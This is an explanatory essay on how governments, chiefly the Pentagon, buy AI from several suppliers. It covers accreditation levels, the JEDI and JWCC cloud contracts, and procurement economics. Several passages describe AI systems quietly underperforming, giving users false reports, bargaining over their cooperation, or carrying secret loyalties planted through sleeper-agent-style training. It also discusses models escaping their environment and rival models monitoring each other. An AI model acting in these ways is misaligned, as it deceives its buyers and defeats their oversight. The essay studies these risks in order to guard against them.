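# Buying AI from several suppliers so that none becomes indispensable

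## How governments buy AI, and what makes a supplier indispensable

Governments buy much of their general-purpose AI from companies that also sell it to the public. The United States Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) takes a "commercial-first approach", according to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025). A supplier is a company that sells a government AI models or access to them. A developer is a company that trains its own models. Many companies are both, but some suppliers only resell or host models a developer has trained.

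Multi-sourcing means keeping two or more suppliers able to do the same job. Its advocates want to avoid making any one company or AI system indispensable, meaning that removing it would do the government more harm than it can bear. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in May 2026 that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). He had in mind Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which the Pentagon had ordered off its systems earlier that year.

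How much a second supplier helps depends on what it supplies, because a military AI service consists of several products stacked on one another.

### The layers of a military AI service

The bottom layer is the chips that do the calculation. A cloud host owns the data centres and rents out computing time on those chips. The model, a trained program that takes in a request and produces an answer, runs in those data centres. An integrator's software connects the model to the government's own files and controls who may see each file. The top layer is the application, the tool that a planner or a recruiter uses.

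Anthropic and Palantir announced a stack of this kind in November 2024. Anthropic had trained the model, Claude. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built Claude into its AI Platform, the software officials would use. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, provided the computers and a service for running models on them. Palantir and AWS already had approval to handle secret data, so officials could use Claude for classified work in their environment. An official using the software depended on all three companies and on whoever made the chips.

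The integrator's layer gets the least attention, though it holds some of the most valuable material. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes an intelligence analyst who asks for the latest count of warships in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a private library that contains only documents she has clearance to read, then passes the relevant extracts to the model, which writes the answer. If she works on Iraq and asks about Chinese military technology, she gets nothing, because her library has no such reports and the model was not trained on them. Such systems often delete the exchange afterwards.

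In principle, this design makes the model easier to replace, because the secrets are stored in the library and another model could read the same extracts. But it also makes the government depend on the integrator that converts the files, indexes them and maintains the access rules. A government that changes integrator may have to redo much of that work. Software people call this lock-in, meaning dependence that grows because data, programs and staff habits are fitted to one supplier.

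A buyer can therefore have many suppliers in one layer and only one in another. The CDAO noted in 2025 that the US Army's workspace for language models gave military staff a choice of many recent models, but they reached all of them through software from one company, Ask Sage. On the classified networks, the model layer had too few suppliers. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that, of the four developers the Pentagon had first lined up for its general AI platform, only Anthropic also had models in classified work.

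The same caution applies to the Pentagon's remedy, because the eight companies it signed do not all supply interchangeable models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* promises an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". But Nvidia is best known as a chipmaker, and Michael described Microsoft and AWS as infrastructure companies. Both had worked in classified environments for years, and San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* found it unclear whether the agreements changed much for them. Nvidia and the startup Reflection also make open models, whose key components outsiders can take and build on.

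### Accreditation, and why a model cannot simply be switched on

Before a cloud service may handle military data, officials must accredit it, or judge it secure enough for data of a given sensitivity. The Pentagon expresses sensitivity as an "impact level", which combines how confidential the data is with how much harm a leak, corruption or outage would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the security rules for these services, defines four levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025): 2, 4, 5 and 6. The numbering has gaps because DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into levels 2 and 4, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* explains. A December 2025 edition of the rules keeps the same four levels, according to *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, a page by the commercial vendor Knox Systems.

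Level 5 is the highest level for unclassified data. It covers unclassified data from national security systems, as well as information that a law or policy requires officials to protect, when its owner wants more protection than level 4 gives. Level 6 covers classified information up to secret. Breaking Defense calls "level 7" a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, and DefenseScoop applies it to cloud environments for top secret data. DISA's guide covers data only up to secret and leaves anything above that to other policies. An earlier edition had a section on services beyond level 6, but DISA removed it to avoid confusion, according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

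Several rules in the DISA guide prevent a model approved for level 5 from moving immediately to level 6.

- DISA approves a specific service and not the company behind it. A company with one approved product starts again with the next.
- A level 6 service must run on infrastructure that is dedicated to it and separate from the company's other infrastructure. Users reach it over private connections to the military's secret network. The company has to build a second copy of its service there.
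- The buildings and the staff need security clearances. A company can get a facility clearance only once it has a government contract that calls for one, so a newcomer with no cleared facility cannot obtain level 6 approval before it wins a contract.
- DISA's approval is provisional. The office that wants to use the service must then assess its own application and formally accept the remaining risk.

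Approval does travel downwards: a service that passes at a high level automatically receives the lower ones.

The clearance rule matters most for multi-sourcing because a government must sign with newcomers before they can be approved for secret work, so it cannot keep a pool of pre-approved ones to call on when needed. A newcomer can get approved faster by running its service in another company's approved environment, as Anthropic did with Palantir and AWS, although its own service still needs an assessment. It then depends on its host, because under DISA's rules a service may lose its approval if the service beneath it does. DISA calls revocation an extreme measure, so this is unlikely, but two models on the same host could lose approval together.

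The work is slow even at level 5. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February 2026 that the company's chatbot would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. In June an OpenAI official expected it to launch in early July, but it went live on 31 August. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". The Pentagon has to find computing capacity, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. DISA builds the environment, while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways to break into it and ways the model might get out.

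Newer entrants said the military had cut the time for joining secret and top secret networks from 18 months or longer to under three months, according to Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026). These companies have an interest in the deals, and when the eight agreements came out, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all the companies had full authorization yet. If the figure is even roughly right, the government controls a good part of how long it takes to bring in a replacement.

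### What the buyer loses when a supplier leaves

The size of a contract is a poor guide to whether the supplier is indispensable. In July 2025 the CDAO gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI one contract each, all with the same ceiling of $200 million. Yet work on the classified networks would have stopped without Anthropic and changed very little without any one of the others.

A better test is to imagine the supplier gone and count what the buyer loses. A Pentagon team and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an AI agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. If the model behind that agent disappeared, the unit would spend 85 more hours each time it did the task until it got another model working to the same standard, a period called the switching time. The loss could exceed 85 hours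 if the people who knew the old method had moved on. If the replacement were worse, part of the loss would be permanent.

DISA's rules suggest that an orderly departure takes about six months. A cloud company that expects to change hands must give six months' notice, partly so that military users have time to retrieve their data and leave. The Pentagon also allowed about six months to remove Claude. Staff and contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give it up because they thought the alternatives were inferior. The migration of classified work was still under way in September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

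A company that knows it is hard to replace can refuse to serve, raise its price or attach conditions. Anthropic, for example, wanted contract terms that would keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). This sort of leverage is open, so the buyer knows who is asking for what and can negotiate, sue or shop elsewhere.

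An AI system could have a different kind of leverage. Without the knowledge of the company that sells it, it might perform below its ability, give its users false reports, or make its cooperation conditional on getting something in return. The NSA's search for ways a model might escape its environment suggests that officials already treat the system itself as a possible source of trouble. This evidence is thin, since it comes from a remark by one unnamed former official and concerns precautions rather than an incident.

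A second source can be a second reseller, model or developer, and each protects against different problems. If a ministry gets the same model through two resellers, it can switch when one doubles its price, but if the model is faulty or disloyal, both resellers deliver the same fault. A ministry that buys two separately trained models from one developer has some protection against a bad model but none if the developer stops supplying it. In the Claude case, customers of Palantir and AWS had to give up the model even though neither company had any part in the dispute with the developer over terms.

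### Forms of multi-sourcing

People use "multi-sourcing" for several arrangements that work differently on the day a supplier leaves. Suppose a school relies on a bus company that stops work one Monday morning.

| Arrangement | At the school | That Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with several suppliers | Three companies have signed, but only one runs buses | No bus comes; the other two must first find drivers and learn the routes |
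| Several suppliers live on the same task | Two companies each carry half the children | Half the children arrive, and more if the second company has spare seats |
| A standby, tested but idle | A second company keeps buses in a garage and drives the routes once a month | The standby buses run, perhaps a little late |
| Different suppliers for different tasks | One company carries the children, another delivers the lunches | The lunches arrive and the children do not |
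| Suppliers that check each other | A second company sends an inspector to ride along | The inspector has no bus to offer |

Only the shared routes and the tested standby get children to school, and the shared routes can carry every child only if the buses have spare seats. For AI, the equivalent of spare seats is spare computing capacity, which on a classified network means hardware inside the accredited environment.

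The Pentagon had contracts with four AI developers, but its GenAI.mil platform opened in December 2025 with only one model, Google's Gemini. The platform added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, more than a year after the contracts were awarded. By then, over 1.7 million people had used it, according to MeriTalk.

The Pentagon now has three models available for unclassified work, so a clerk who loses access to ChatGPT can use Gemini instead. Habit may weaken that protection. One official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for text-based work. Dividing work that way is sensible, but if whole offices do it, they move towards relying on a single supplier for each kind of work. ChatGPT Mil, the military version, also lets staff set up projects and custom assistants, according to the Department of War. Staff who switched to Gemini would probably have to rebuild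 them.

Using several models side by side has another benefit that keeping an unused standby lacks. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology who used to advise the Pentagon, told DefenseScoop that people with several models can compare their answers, accuracy and speed and learn that the systems differ. This is an informal way of having systems check each other, and it helps more against the leverage of an AI system than against that of a company. Everyone notices when a company refuses to serve, and the buyer can switch to the standby, but when a model quietly does poor work, the buyer won't know to switch until someone compares its answers with another model's.

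## What has been proposed, and for what purpose

American officials who argue for buying AI from several suppliers mostly worry about the suppliers' leverage. They want to be able to leave a supplier, and to get a fair price and acceptable terms while they stay. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI worry more about systems that secretly serve someone other than the buyer. Both groups recommend using several suppliers, but a policy written for one purpose may do little for the other.

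### Bargaining power and continuity

The Pentagon's current policy came out of its dispute with Anthropic. At a technology fair in Washington in May 2026, Emil Michael promised that "never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model". His explanation was mostly about continuity. In Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026), he said that adding a model to a classified system takes a lot of work, so he couldn't easily replace Claude with a few other models.

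Michael also cared about terms of use. He called the agreements with eight companies a "counterstatement" to the dispute, because the companies had declared their support for "all lawful use cases". Anthropic had refused that condition. Once eight companies have accepted it, another company that objects has less bargaining power. The agreements could have that effect as soon as the companies signed them, whereas a replacement model can't take over any work until engineers install it and officials approve it.

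Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, said in a Nextgov/FCW interview carried by Washington Technology that the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers". He said defence officials did not want to commit to one model and find six months later that they needed another, and that they were asking cloud companies to make their services connect with one another. Oracle sells such services and gains from this policy, so his account is not neutral. He also expected different models to suit different jobs, such as writing code, analysing data or managing supplies. That could again leave the Pentagon with one supplier for each kind of work.

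The civilian side of the US government has more detailed rules. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, told federal agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". Russell Vought directs the White House Office of Management and Budget. The stated aim of his memorandum, known to officials as M-25-22, is to get the best products at lower cost to the taxpayer.

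The memorandum sets out what an agency should do at each stage of a purchase. Before buying, the agency should ask for demonstrations and look for anything that would make leaving expensive, such as data stored in a form that another company would have to convert. When it invites bids, it should favour offers with clear licences, open pricing, and data and models that it can move elsewhere. The contract must contain protections against lock-in, which can include requiring the supplier to pass on what it has learned and letting the agency keep code and models produced under the contract. As soon as the agency decides not to renew, it should work out with the supplier how to transfer the data.

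Vought also suggests favouring companies that don't use minimum spending requirements, bulk pricing or exclusive discounts. Such terms save money at first, but they make it more expensive to buy from a second supplier. An agency that follows this advice may have to give up a discount to stay free to leave.

Agencies must also be able to test a system regularly, using data that they choose and that the supplier should not be able to see. Vought wanted to know whether systems do what agencies bought them for. This testing might also catch a model that does well on familiar tests but badly in actual use, although a model that hides its behaviour until a particular occasion could still pass.

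M-25-22 makes it cheaper to leave a supplier, but it does not require any agency to keep a second one in use. It also exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI bought as a component of a national security system. It therefore largely excludes the classified military work in which Claude was hardest to replace.

### Protection against subverted systems

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers. No such systems existed when they wrote, but they noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years.

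One proposed route to a coup depends on a secret loyalty, which means that an AI system has been trained to secretly serve someone other than whoever it appears to serve. For example, the head of an AI company might replace most of his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then order them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to the one after it. Eventually the company's systems would help to design drones for the army, and the drones would be loyal to him too. Inspecting the drones on delivery may not help, because the systems that built them could have worked hard to get them through the tests.

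The report cites "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them, as evidence that this is more than speculation. Those experiments support the claim that a model can hide a goal, but they are far from showing that a loyalty would survive several generations of models and an army's own checks.

Davidson and his co-authors propose that no government should develop military AI with a single provider. In one version of this rule, which they call "balance of production", several companies would supply autonomous weapons, so that a company that had subverted its own weapons would control too few to carry out a coup.

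The proposal also requires different AI developers to provide the systems that design an army's weapons and the systems that pilot them, because having several weapons makers is not enough. If three manufacturers each deliver a third of the army's drones but all use one developer's AI to write the control software, that developer could subvert the whole fleet.

This condition also gives some protection against hackers. AI systems designing weapons in a hurry might reuse the same software in most of them, so a hacker who found a few flaws could take over most of the force. Weapons designed with different developers' systems would be less likely to share those flaws, unless the developers had all borrowed the same code.

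It is hard to know how finely a government would need to divide its purchases. The Forethought report notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A company that controlled a third of the drones might be able to do the same, especially if they included those stationed around the capital. The other two thirds would help only if someone could order them to act in time. Rulers who practise counterbalancing, keeping rival armed forces so that none can seize power, also assume that the other forces could be ordered to act in time.

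If several developers have similarly capable AI systems, a government could also use one developer's system to monitor another's wherever the stakes are high. For example, one model might plan troop movements while another checks each order for signs that it serves a private purpose. This would limit the harm a single disloyal system could do. But if one developer is far ahead, its systems may be able to hide things from the others, and that developer may be the only organisation with enough expertise to inspect them.

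Signing contracts with several suppliers would not guarantee that protection either. In one of the report's imagined coups, an army has several AI advisers, but most of its staff use the best one. A group of officers hacks it and makes it tell all its users at once that the coup has the army's support and is already settled. The other advisers could contradict this, but few staff use them.

Multi-sourcing also does not restrain a leader who controls the systems openly. If five companies' drones all obey the president, he can use them all against the legislature. As well as multi-sourcing, the report therefore proposes that systems should refuse illegal orders, that no single person should command enough of them to stage a coup, and that autonomous weapons should have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. Davidson and his co-authors say they have "significant uncertainty"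 about which specific rules would work best.

### The case for a single supplier

The Pentagon made a detailed case for relying on one company in 2018. That July it invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The winner was to host 80 percent of the Pentagon's applications. Oracle wanted the work divided and protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts. GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018) records the Pentagon's reasons.

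The contracting officer's main concern was security. Inside one cloud, she wrote, protection is largely standard and automatic, and the system keeps users in separate compartments, "like a honeycomb". Staff have to set up connections between clouds by hand, and a mistake at either end gives an attacker a way in. A department with four clouds has more of these connections to look after than one with a single cloud.

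She also argued that using several suppliers would hinder machine learning, which needs large amounts of data in a usable form. The department already had more than 500 separate cloud efforts, according to Federal News Network's account of a report it sent to Congress in May 2018. Officials complained that these efforts scattered the data and made it harder to analyse. They wanted to gather it in a single "data lake", as Washington Technology's *DOD's JEDI report to Congress still leaves unanswered questions* (2018) put it.

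Another problem was the shortage of skilled staff. The deputy director of the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's in-house technology team, testified that bringing in even one supplier's system was "a big lift already". The Defense Department had to connect it to many kinds of older systems and learn how to judge its risks. He did not think the department had enough technical experts to do this well with several suppliers at once.

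Officials told Congress that using one supplier would also be faster and cheaper. With several, the department would have to hold a new competition for each order. The department also wanted cloud services for troops in the field, at the "tactical edge", and no company had yet made the investment this required. If there were several suppliers, each would have to make that investment, and the department expected to pay more without getting much more in return.

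The plan did allow the department to leave its supplier. The department could decline to extend the contract after the first two-year period. Bidders had to quote prices for planning and testing a move of the department's data and programs elsewhere. The department would own the data, and programs would run in "containers", packages that make software easier to transfer. The strongest case for a single supplier therefore includes both a deeply integrated system and a tested plan for leaving it.

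GAO rejected Oracle's protest in November 2018, even though federal law generally favors multiple awards for such contracts and most of the companies that advised the Pentagon had recommended multiple awards. The Pentagon's inspector general later called the choice of a single company "reasonable", according to Windows Central's *Pentagon IG says Microsoft JEDI contract awarded fairly, but review not definitive*. These findings carry limited weight here. GAO largely defers to the department on such choices and checks whether its reasons are reasonable, so it did not have to decide that one supplier was better than four.

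The Pentagon cancelled JEDI, its single-award cloud computing contract, before the arrangement could be tested. Google had withdrawn before bidding and gave the single award as one of its reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Microsoft won the contract in 2019. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility might have influenced the result, according to AFP's *Pentagon scraps $10 bn cloud contract amid Amazon-Microsoft rift* (2021). When the Pentagon cancelled the contract on 6 July 2021, it cited changed requirements, a better understanding of cloud computing and advances in the industry, according to Janes' *Pentagon cancels JEDI cloud computing contract*.

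The legal fight makes it hard to treat the cancellation as a judgment on using a single supplier, but it does weaken the argument that a single supplier saves time. The department had to start again three years after inviting bids. A ten-year contract with only one winner gives the losers a strong reason to sue, and officials who counted the time saved by not holding a competition for each order seem to have underestimated this risk.

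### What replaced JEDI

The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) replaced JEDI. John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer, said in remarks carried by Joint Base San Antonio that several clouds would serve the department in a way that JEDI's "single award, single cloud structure simply cannot do". In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share up to $9 billion in work (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). According to the Department of Defense, the award came 17 months after the plan was announced.

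The four companies compete for each order, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Officials Detail Competitive Task Order Process For New JWCC Cloud Contract* (2022). This puts pressure on prices, but it doesn't give each office a backup cloud. If an office puts all its programs on Amazon's cloud, an Amazon failure stops its work just as it would under a contract with Amazon alone. The department as a whole is better protected, because other offices may have chosen Microsoft.

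Amazon received 55 percent of the roughly $1 billion the department had committed, and Microsoft received 28 percent, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). That leaves about 17 percent for Google and Oracle together. MeriTalk's *DISA to Launch JWCC Next in FY2026 Second Quarter* puts the total at more than $3 billion in orders. The larger figure may include the full value of orders that the department has only partly paid for, but neither outlet explains the difference. The Pentagon plans to open the successor contract to more companies, including small ones, and expects to award its main part in the third quarter of 2027.

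JEDI's arguments are strongest for two layers of an AI service, the cloud and the integrator's software, which hold the data and the access rules. A department could keep both with one company and still let several models read the same extracts, without scattering its data. The shortage of skilled staff is harder to avoid, because every new model needs testing and approval. Michael's 2026 complaint about the difficulty of joining classified systems closely resembles what the Defense Digital Service said in 2018.

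More suppliers can also mean more risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier independently has a 5 percent chance of delivering a subverted model. With three suppliers, the chance that at least one model is subverted rises to about 14 percent, while the chance that all three are falls to about 1 in 8,000. Three suppliers are therefore worse than one if a single bad model is enough to leak the government's secrets, but far better if a plot needs all three models. If all three have the same hidden fault from a shared source, the chance that they all fail together rises back towards 5 percent.

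### Owning or inspecting the model

A government could instead make itself less dependent on any supplier by keeping its own copy of a model. The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model answers, so a government can run it on its own computers. The developer cannot switch that copy off, raise its price or alter it without the government's knowledge. Vought's memorandum leaves room for this approach by listing open-source licences among the things agencies can look for when they compare bids.

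Keeping its own copy of a model is a strong option for a government that wants continuity, perhaps stronger than a contract with a second company, which can also refuse to serve. The government still needs computers, engineers and security approval. The copy also does not improve by itself, so if the developer stops releasing new versions, the government must improve the old one or fall behind.

Owning the weights gives less protection against a secret loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors want independent auditors to inspect the model's internals and its training data. Ideally, auditors would also get the training code and a record of every change to it, where techniques for planting a loyalty may be much easier to find. A government that receives only the weights lacks the training data, the code and the record of changes. It can take a digital fingerprint of the model and use it to check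 for later tampering, but that check won't detect a loyalty that was there from the beginning.

A state that built its own model would have all of this material, and could decide what the model learns and guard it closely. The Forethought report gives some of the best reasons for such a project, although it advises against one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Centralizing development could ease the race between companies, pay for more safety research and make it harder for foreign spies to steal a model.

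The objection is that the state would then be its own single supplier. If its project were far ahead of everyone else, no outsider would know enough to check the work, and the project's own auditors might rely on AI systems with the same hidden loyalty. A fault in the model would reach every ministry that used it. State ownership removes the risk that a company will stop supplying the state, but it offers little protection from senior officials, who might keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

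The report suggests that if a government insists on a central project, the project should let several organisations sell access to its systems. Those sellers could compete on price and service, but because they would be reselling the same model, they would all pass on any hidden loyalties it had.

### The second source each purpose needs

A buyer who wants better terms needs an alternative that the current supplier believes the buyer could use. The alternative doesn't have to be running already. Google and Oracle get little of the JWCC money, but Amazon knows that they can bid for the next order. A threat to switch is less credible when switching would be slow and painful, as it was for the Pentagon when it depended on Claude for classified work.

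Continuity requires an alternative that is already approved for the same network, connected to the same files and familiar to the staff, with enough computing capacity to take on the work. It helps if the alternative is very similar to the system it replaces. If a second company hosts the same open-weight model, staff can keep using their existing instructions and tools, and they may hardly notice the change.

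That second copy is useless against subversion, because it contains whatever was hidden in the first. To guard against subversion, a government needs a model that different people trained independently, on data and code that the same culprit could not have reached. Under Forethought's condition, the AI systems that helped to build it must also come from a different developer. The government also has to use it alongside the original, because an unused model produces no answers that could expose false ones from the original.

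Some of these needs conflict. The more alike two models are, the faster staff can switch between them, but the more likely the models are to share a fault. A government that wants both a quick replacement and an independent check may need to pay for two different backups.

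## What economic theory predicts

Before a government pays for two backups, it needs some idea of how much it depends on each supplier. One way to put a number on this is to compare what it gets from all its suppliers with what it would get if one of them left. Let V be the value the government obtains from a set of suppliers, before it pays them. A supplier's indispensability is then:

V(all suppliers) − V(all suppliers except that one)

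The unit could be hours of work saved or the most the government would pay, as long as it uses the same unit throughout.

Suppose system A alone is worth 100 to a ministry and system B alone is worth 90. Having both is still worth only 100, because B does the same work as A slightly less well. If the ministry has only A, losing it reduces that value by 100. If it has both, losing A reduces the value by 10, and losing B doesn't reduce it at all. The ministry therefore depends on A much less once it also has B, even though A works exactly as well as before.

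This gives the size of the loss, but the government still has to judge whether it could bear that loss. A recruiting office might cope for a while with losing all 100, whereas an air-defence unit might not be able to lose 10.

### How a second supplier changes the bargain

The ministry's dependence on A also affects what it pays. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains from cooperation according to what each party contributes. If the parties join a group one at a time, each adds some amount to the value the group can produce. That amount depends on who has already joined, so each party receives the average of what it adds across every possible order of joining, which is called its Shapley value.

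If the ministry can deal only with A, the two can arrive in either order. Neither can produce anything without the other, so the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each averages 50 across the two orders, so the ministry pays A 50 for a service worth 100.

With B there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Ministry adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
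| Ministry, B, A | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| A, ministry, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, ministry, A | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| A, B, ministry | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, ministry | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **65** | **20** | **15** |

The ministry now keeps 65 and pays 35, with 20 going to A and 15 to B. It is 15 better off, although the service is no better than with A alone.

A weaker rival would help the ministry less, so if B alone were worth 50, the ministry would keep only about 58. In general, each point of value that B could provide alone adds a sixth of a point to the ministry's share and takes a third of a point from A's. Each additional rival also helps, but by less than the one before. With B at its original value, adding a third supplier as good as B would raise the ministry's share from 65 to 72.5, half the gain from adding B.

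The ministry's gain from having two suppliers disappears if A and B act as a bloc. The ministry then faces one party that controls the whole 100, and each side gets 50 again. The suppliers together receive 50 instead of 35, so they have a good reason to combine. They could do so without merging if both refused to serve the ministry unless it accepted the same terms.

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing gains and may not predict what suppliers will charge. If A and B bid hard against each other, and their systems cost almost nothing to run, B would accept a very small payment rather than get no work. The ministry could then get 90 of value from B almost free, so A could charge only about 10 for its better system. The ministry would keep around 90, and B would get nothing. In this example, a second supplier is therefore worth between nothing and about 40 to the ministry, depending on whether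 the suppliers compete.

### What a ready standby is worth

The bargaining example assumes that the ministry can replace A with B immediately. Suppose A yields 10 a month and B yields 9, and A disappears on the first day of the year. If B is ready, the ministry gets 108 over the year instead of 120, so it loses 12. If B needs six months to take over, the ministry gets only 54, so it loses 66. A's indispensability is therefore 12 in the first case and 66 in the second, even though B is the same system in both.

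Readiness saves the difference, 54. If the chance of losing A is 20 percent, readiness is worth 10.8 on average, or 0.9 a month. A standby that costs less than that is worth paying for even if it never gets the ministry a better price.

A budget of 0.9 a month is fairly tight, only a tenth of what B would produce in full use. It is the chance of losing A, multiplied by the months of delay that readiness avoids and by B's monthly value, spread over the year. If officials could approve a replacement in three months instead of six, keeping one ready would be worth only 0.45 a month. Faster approval therefore partly substitutes for a standby, and newer entrants to the Pentagon's classified networks have reported faster approval.

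Readiness is also worth less if the suppliers share a weakness. If half the events that remove A would also remove B, its value is again 0.45. But a supplier may be most likely to leave when the stakes are highest, for example because it objects to a war. If each month lost then is worth three times as much as an ordinary one, the ministry could reasonably spend up to 2.7 a month on readiness.

Having B ready also improves the ministry's bargaining position. The ministry's Shapley value over the year is 60 with A alone, 69 if B needs six months to get ready, and 78 if B is ready from the start. The ministry can't simply add these gains to the insurance value, because once it has lost A, it no longer has two suppliers competing for its business.

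### Splitting an order between rivals

Economists developed much of the theory of second sources in the late 1980s to work out when a government should pay a second company to make the same weapon as the first. Several studied split awards, in which the buyer divides a purchase between competing suppliers, often giving the larger share to the better bid.

*Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (Anton and Yao, 1989) models an auction in which suppliers know each other's costs and the buyer decides after seeing the bids whether to split the work. In this model, when the buyer splits the work, the suppliers' bids have "strong collusive features", but splitting it is also an efficient way to produce the goods.

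Splitting an order between suppliers can lower production costs and still raise the price the buyer pays. Suppose two factories can each make an army's whole order of trucks for 100, or half of it for 40, because rushing out the last trucks is expensive. If the army buys from only one factory, the two undercut each other until the price is about 100. If the army allows a split, each factory can quote 120 for the whole order and 60 for half. The army pays 120 either way, so suppose it splits the order. Each factory then earns 20. A factory that cut its price for the whole order to 119 would win everything but earn only 19, so neither has a reason to undercut the other. The trucks now cost 80 to make instead of 100, but the army pays about 20 more for them.

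This can happen without the factories meeting in secret. They could also settle on lower prices, but neither would gain from that.

*Coordination in Split Award Auctions* (Anton and Yao, 1992) drops the earlier assumption that suppliers know each other's costs, and finds that they still implicitly coordinate their bids. The price of a split is the sum of two quotes, so either supplier can block it by quoting a very high price for its share, and each needs the other's cooperation. As a result, the price of a split does not vary with the suppliers' private costs, and the buyer gets no discount for finding an efficient supplier.

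Each supplier's unit cost might instead be lower when it makes the whole order. Anton, Brusco and Lopomo (2009) allowed for this in *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies*. In their model, suppliers with low costs try to win the whole order, while those with high costs aim for half. The high-cost suppliers also quote a price for the whole order, but set it high so that the buyer will choose the split. Critics of split awards call this "bidding to lose".

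In one worked example, each supplier's cost for the full job is between 1 and 2, and dividing the job between two equally efficient suppliers saves 0.4. A winner-take-all auction costs the buyer 1.67 on average. An auction that allows a split can lower that to 1.58, about 5 percent less. But the model has many stable outcomes, which differ in how low a supplier's costs must be before it bids for the whole job, and in the worst of them the buyer pays about 1.79. Suppliers do at least as well in all of them as under winner-take-all.

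Anton and colleagues also found that the buyer does not gain directly when splitting an order becomes cheaper. In the truck example, if half an order cost 30 to make instead of 40, each factory could quote 140 for the whole order and 70 for half, and the army would pay more than before. The factories could quote these higher prices because a factory that earns more from sharing the order needs a larger profit before it will try to win all of it.

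How much suppliers coordinate in this way probably depends on what they know about each other's costs. Lyon (2000), in *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, took the theory to imply that bidders have strong incentives to collude unless they are unsure of each other's costs, as they might be with a sophisticated technology early in production. AI fits that description fairly well, because companies can look up each other's public prices but can only estimate what it costs a rival to run a new model on a secret network.

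Splitting an order may also be worth a higher price today if it keeps a competitor available for the next one. A company that wins nothing may close its production line and later decide that re-entering isn't worth the cost. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* (Klotz and Chatterjee, 1995) models a buyer who purchases twice from suppliers that face entry costs and whose production costs fall with experience. In some cases, splitting the order lowered the buyer's total expected cost.

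A second supplier can also be a source of information. A government often can't tell whether its supplier's costs are as high as the supplier claims. Demski, Sappington and Spiller (1987), in *Managing Supplier Switching*, considered a buyer whose two possible suppliers have related costs, so that learning about the newcomer's costs reveals something about the incumbent's. They found that it may be best to replace the incumbent even when the newcomer is known to be more expensive, because an incumbent that expects this has less to gain from exaggerating its costs.

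### Investment by a supplier that may lose the work

A government that pays its supplier less may also give it less reason to improve. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, explains that a weapons maker with a fixed-price contract keeps the savings from a cheaper production method until the Pentagon negotiates a lower price, typically after one or two years. The company also hopes to earn this extra profit when it develops a new weapon, but it can expect less if a second company will make the weapon too.

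In *Second Sourcing* (1989), Riordan and Sappington model defence procurement by following a weapon through several stages. They find that a second production source is often of limited value, and that in many cases the expected overall benefit is lower with two sources than with one.

*Repeated Auctions of Incentive Contracts, Investment and Bidding Parity* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) examines the incumbent's choice more closely, using a two-period model. The incumbent invests in the first period, and the buyer sees how it performed and may replace it in the second. The buyer can see what the work cost, but not how efficient the company is or how hard it tried to save money.

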